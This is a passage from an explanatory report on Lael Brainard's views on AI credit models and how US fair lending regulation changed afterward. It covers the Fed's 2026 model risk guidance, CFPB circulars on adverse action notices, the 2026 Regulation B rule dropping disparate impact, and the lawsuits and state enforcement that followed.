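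Brainard expected the vast majority of banks under Fed supervision to get their AI tools from outside vendors. In its guidance on vendors, the Fed asked banks to investigate a company before signing a contract, monitor it afterward and plan for the end of the relationship. Banks were supposed to match their scrutiny to the risk, taking more care with tools that make major decisions or could seriously affect consumers.

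In 2021, Brainard also warned that banks should be cautious about relying fully on a model that has not been tested over time, because finance has a long history of booms and busts. Even a huge data set does not provide that test if it covers only a few good years.

Research supports her caution but does not settle how serious the danger is. Koide warned that machine learning models can deteriorate quickly when the economy or the pool of applicants changes, because they may fit their training data too closely. But Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy found that their machine learning model predicted default better than a commercial credit score, even on data from the 2008 financial crisis. The 2025 study does not help much here because the pandemic disrupted the later data, so Zhao and Cochran tested their models on other months from the same calm period as their training data.

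Brainard also worried that too much regulation could push responsible innovation toward "less regulated and more opaque spaces in the financial system". If a bank finds the rules too burdensome, it may drop a model, while a company without a bank charter can go on using a similar one with less oversight.

Some evidence supports this concern. Koide noted that the model risk guidance did not apply to nonbank lenders, although their investors might demand similar controls. Zhao and Cochran found that nonbanks were more likely to use models with thousands of inputs, while banks often reduced theirs to far fewer. But supervision may simply have led banks to use simpler models, as Brainard might have hoped, so this finding does not show that strict rules drove lending out of banks. None of these studies compares supervised lenders with unsupervised ones, so the evidence that AI can widen access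 is stronger than the evidence that this depends on supervision.

Upstart's experience shows that a supervisor's one-time review of a model soon goes out of date. By the time Relman Colfax, the monitor, had identified a fairer alternative, Upstart had already updated its model, so the monitor could only recommend applying the same tests to later versions. In June 2022, the CFPB ended Upstart's second no-action letter because the company wanted to change its models.

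### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance Brainard relied on. The Fed issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The text of the new guidance keeps much of her approach. It still recommends effective challenge, checks on vendors' models and closer scrutiny of riskier models. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still covers machine learning models that only predict default.

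Banks are now under much less pressure to follow the guidance. The agencies stated that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. They also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Most US banks are far smaller, and these smaller banks are the most likely to depend on vendors.

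The Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and it judges a model's importance by its purpose and how much of the bank's business it affects. Brainard had also wanted extra care for tools that could seriously affect consumers. People denied credit under a small loan program might be seriously affected even if the program's model matters little to the bank's finances.

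The OCC went further and withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The same month, FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) set out practices that other banks can consult, drawn from discussions with banks in a working group that the OCC had convened. The agencies also said they would soon ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

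## How did her stance compare with that of the CFPB and other regulators?

In 2018, Brainard started from a view shared by others in Washington, that regulators should first ask whether existing rules already dealt with a risk from AI. She cited the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that had given agencies this advice. The Treasury had reached a similar conclusion about finance. Regulators differed more over whether lenders needed new guidance, how much rejected applicants should be told, and whether lenders should be liable for unintentional discrimination.

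### Did lenders need new guidance?

In December 2019 the Fed, the CFPB, the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the credit union regulator issued a mostly encouraging joint statement on alternative data. They said such data could help lenders assess people whom credit reports miss, and that data on how people manage their money, such as bank account cash flow, might carry less risk than other kinds. They reminded lenders to comply with fair lending law but added no new requirements.

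That statement was more about data than models. In January 2021, Brainard said regulators should "make clear our expectations" for managing the risks of AI, though she did not say what those expectations should be. ABA Banking Journal's *Brainard* (2021) reported that the agencies were already drafting a request for information to help them decide whether banks needed more clarity.

The same five agencies published the request that March. Five of its 17 questions were about fair lending. The agencies asked how a lender can check that an AI model complies with the law, reduce the risk of bias, and identify the reasons for a refusal when the model is complex. They also asked whether banks' usual methods of controlling models helped or hindered fair lending reviews.

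Bank trade groups mostly answered that existing law and guidance already covered AI, and warned against detailed new rules. Civil rights groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), wanted the agencies to treat discrimination as a form of model risk and to tell lenders plainly that they should search for less discriminatory alternatives. Brainard was somewhere between the two groups, since she thought the existing rules were the right starting point but did not assume they were enough.

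The agencies issued no joint guidance on fair lending in AI models before Brainard left the Fed in February 2023. In April 2026 they were again planning to ask for public comment.

The CFPB took a different approach under Kathleen Kraninger, its director from December 2018 to January 2021. It offered companies no-action letters, in which the agency states that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a particular product. It made these letters quicker to obtain in 2019 and gave Upstart its second in November 2020. A letter gives one company some certainty, but other lenders can learn little from it about what they have to do. Rohit Chopra, who became director in October 2021, ended the policy a year later and relied more on statements addressed to the whole market.

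### How much should a notice explain?

Brainard concluded in 2018 that lenders had to find a way to explain AI decisions. In a July 2020 post, CFPB staff put more weight on what lenders could leave out. They stressed that the rules were flexible enough for AI and pointed to the official commentary's limits on how much a lender has to explain. They also acknowledged that lenders were unsure which methods of explaining a model were good enough, and invited them to test ideas under the agency's innovation policies.

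Chopra's CFPB read the same rules more strictly. In a May 2022 circular, it said that a lender must not use a complex model for credit decisions if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for them. Brainard anticipated this in her 2018 reading of the rules, but she had not said what a lender should do if it could not explain its model.

The circular also addressed post hoc explanations, whose use Brainard had left to banks' judgment. The CFPB warned in a footnote that such methods only approximate a model and that a lender must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

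A second circular, in September 2023, covered how detailed the reasons must be. Regulation B comes with a sample form listing common reasons for refusal, and some lenders treated it as a checklist. The CFPB said a lender could not pick the closest item on the list if it did not describe the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". On that reading, CompuCredit might have had to tell some customers that it had counted their payments for marriage counseling against them.

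This was closer to the "actionable information" Brainard wanted, but a lender still did not have to tell the customer how much to change.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, had taken a similar position in April 2020. Its staff advised that companies that use algorithms to deny people credit should give specific reasons, which requires knowing what data the model uses and how.

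Brainard's speeches were not legally binding, and she said in a 2018 footnote that the views were her own and not necessarily the Board's. The CFPB's circulars were statements of policy, so they did not create legal duties either. But the CFPB could examine and sue lenders, and it wrote the circulars partly to tell other enforcers, such as state attorneys general, how it read the law. A compliance officer could safely ignore a governor's remarks but not a circular.

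Circulars are also easy to revoke. In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents of various kinds in a single notice. The duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so it did not depend on any of those documents. The CFPB's summary of its 2026 changes, in *12 CFR Part 1002*, still includes adverse action notices among the subjects the regulation covers.

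### Should regulators pursue unintended discrimination?

Brainard publicly worried about models that discriminate unintentionally, but she did not state a legal conclusion. Chopra's CFPB looked for such models. In a January 2025 supervisory report, it described examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models could have more than 1,000 inputs. Examiners themselves used publicly available software to build alternative models. Like Model B in the first section's example, some of these appeared to reduce the gaps between groups while predicting about as well as the lenders' models.

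Other regulators' statements were closer to Brainard's, though their powers differed. The OCC treated AI mainly as a model risk issue and covered it in an August 2021 handbook for its examiners. FTC staff warned in April 2021 that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could break the law. The FTC could sue online lenders that the Fed did not supervise. Michael Barr, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2022, echoed Brainard in a July 2023 speech on fair housing, saying that AI could perpetuate bias in its training data and lead to digital redlining.

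The federal position changed sharply in 2025. In an April executive order, President Trump declared it US policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. In July, the OCC removed disparate impact from its fair lending examinations. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the CFPB's new rule as one of several steps to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement.

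The CFPB (2025) proposed that rule on November 13 and gave the public until December 15 to comment. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics objected that 30 days over Thanksgiving was too little time for a change of this size, and the agency replied that the number and detail of the comments showed the time was sufficient. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, without substantive changes, and the rule took effect on July 21.

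### What the 2026 rule allows

Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for an effects test. The CFPB says a neutral practice is still illegal if it works as a proxy and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The proxies Brainard described in 2021 mostly arise unintentionally.

Under the new rule, a credit card company could therefore keep Model A from the first section's example, even with Model B available, unless it chose Model A to disadvantage Group 2. The case is harder if a lender tests its model, finds that the model has created a proxy for race, and keeps using it. A plaintiff could offer the test results as evidence of intent, although knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. Some lenders may therefore decide that it is safer not to test their models.

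Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race from other data to test their own models. The CFPB declined, saying the subject was too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws, but it did not forbid the practice.

The rule also affects advertising, which was one of Brainard's main examples of AI bias. Regulation B prohibits lenders from discouraging people from applying because of a protected characteristic. The CFPB narrowed this prohibition to words and images that express an intent to discriminate, and specified that encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging people outside the intended audience. If a lender uses an audience tool like the one Sapiezynski and colleagues tested, and few Black users see the offer, that alone would not break the discouragement rule.

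The new rule also prohibits for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to restrict who can join a special purpose credit program. These programs serve people who would otherwise probably be refused credit or get worse terms. For-profit lenders could previously limit a program to members of a particular race or sex if it met certain conditions, which gave them one way to deliberately narrow gaps.

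The CFPB did not change the Fed's rules for motor vehicle dealers. Some supporters of the new rule asked the CFPB to coordinate with the Fed on the dealer rules, and the CFPB said it was available to consult.

### The case for and against the rule

The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of ECOA. The Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court read those words as referring to the results of an action. Employment law has a similar phrase. ECOA, by contrast, only forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a listed characteristic. The CFPB concluded that this wording covers only intentional discrimination, regardless of the committee reports.

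Opponents answered that another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), also doesn't mention effects. It forbids businesses to "discriminate" in real estate transactions, including home loans, "because of" race. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact. This is probably the most awkward comparison for the CFPB, because section 805(a) covers lending and is worded much like ECOA.

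The CFPB replied that the Court had barely analyzed the wording of section 805(a) and had relied on the surrounding provisions. One of these protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA has exemptions too, but the CFPB argued that they protect conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about an applicant's marital status. On this view, nothing in ECOA suggests that Congress meant to prohibit practices because of their effects.

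Opponents pointed to the section on punitive damages, which tells courts to consider how far a lender's violation "was intentional". They argued that this implies some violations are unintentional, so ECOA must cover more than disparate treatment. The CFPB thought the phrase might only distinguish degrees of intent, such as acting on purpose and acting recklessly.

The court decisions slightly favor the opponents. The Ninth Circuit appeals court accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA in 1982. The Fifth Circuit did so in 1987, but the Supreme Court later set that decision aside on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed without deciding that such claims were possible. Opponents said that no court had held that ECOA does not allow them. The CFPB pointed out that neither of the two favorable decisions analyzed the statute's text.

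The two sides also disagreed about how disparate-impact liability affects lending. The CFPB feared that lenders would consider race when designing their policies in order to avoid lawsuits, which it thought raised constitutional problems. Opponents said that the CFPB had given no examples of this, and that a loan to one person, unlike a college place, is not taken from someone else. A lender that tries several neutral models and chooses the one with the smallest racial gap must look at race in its testing, but it still scores every applicant with the same formula.

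Many opponents said that the effects test matters most for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The CFPB answered that the test may burden developers in ways that "could impair the use of AI-driven models to expand credit access", but it did not base its decision on that burden. It said that Congress had made the choice, so policy arguments could not change the outcome. Brainard shared the goal of wider access but saw biased models as a threat to it.

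### Lawsuits and state law

Opponents have challenged the rule in two federal courts. On May 27, 2026, NFHA, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two fair lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington, DC. They claim the agency exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and skipped required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They also dispute the appointment of the agency's acting director, Russell Vought.

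They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) pointed out. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, so lenders are likely to operate under the new rule for some time. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well decide that ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

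The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, said that discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products" (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

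Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may not be liable for what they do in the meantime, because ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

Lenders have other reasons to test their models. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and some states enforce their own laws against disparate impact. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Brainard had raised a general concern about the use of education data in 2016. The settlement set specific requirements for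 Earnest, including regular testing.

More states may follow. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

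One anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks would probably not change their fair lending programs much, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims. This prediction seems most likely to hold for large lenders operating in many states. A lender that makes no mortgages and operates only in states without their own disparate impact laws has much less reason to search for a less discriminatory model.

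Barr, who is still a Fed governor, has repeated Brainard's 2022 argument to senators that similar activities should face similar rules. In a conversation published as NCRC's *Michael Barr* (2026), he said "it shouldn't matter whether you're a Fintech or a bank" when it comes to obeying fair lending law. But what a lender has to do about an unintended gap now depends on the type of loan and the state where it lends.
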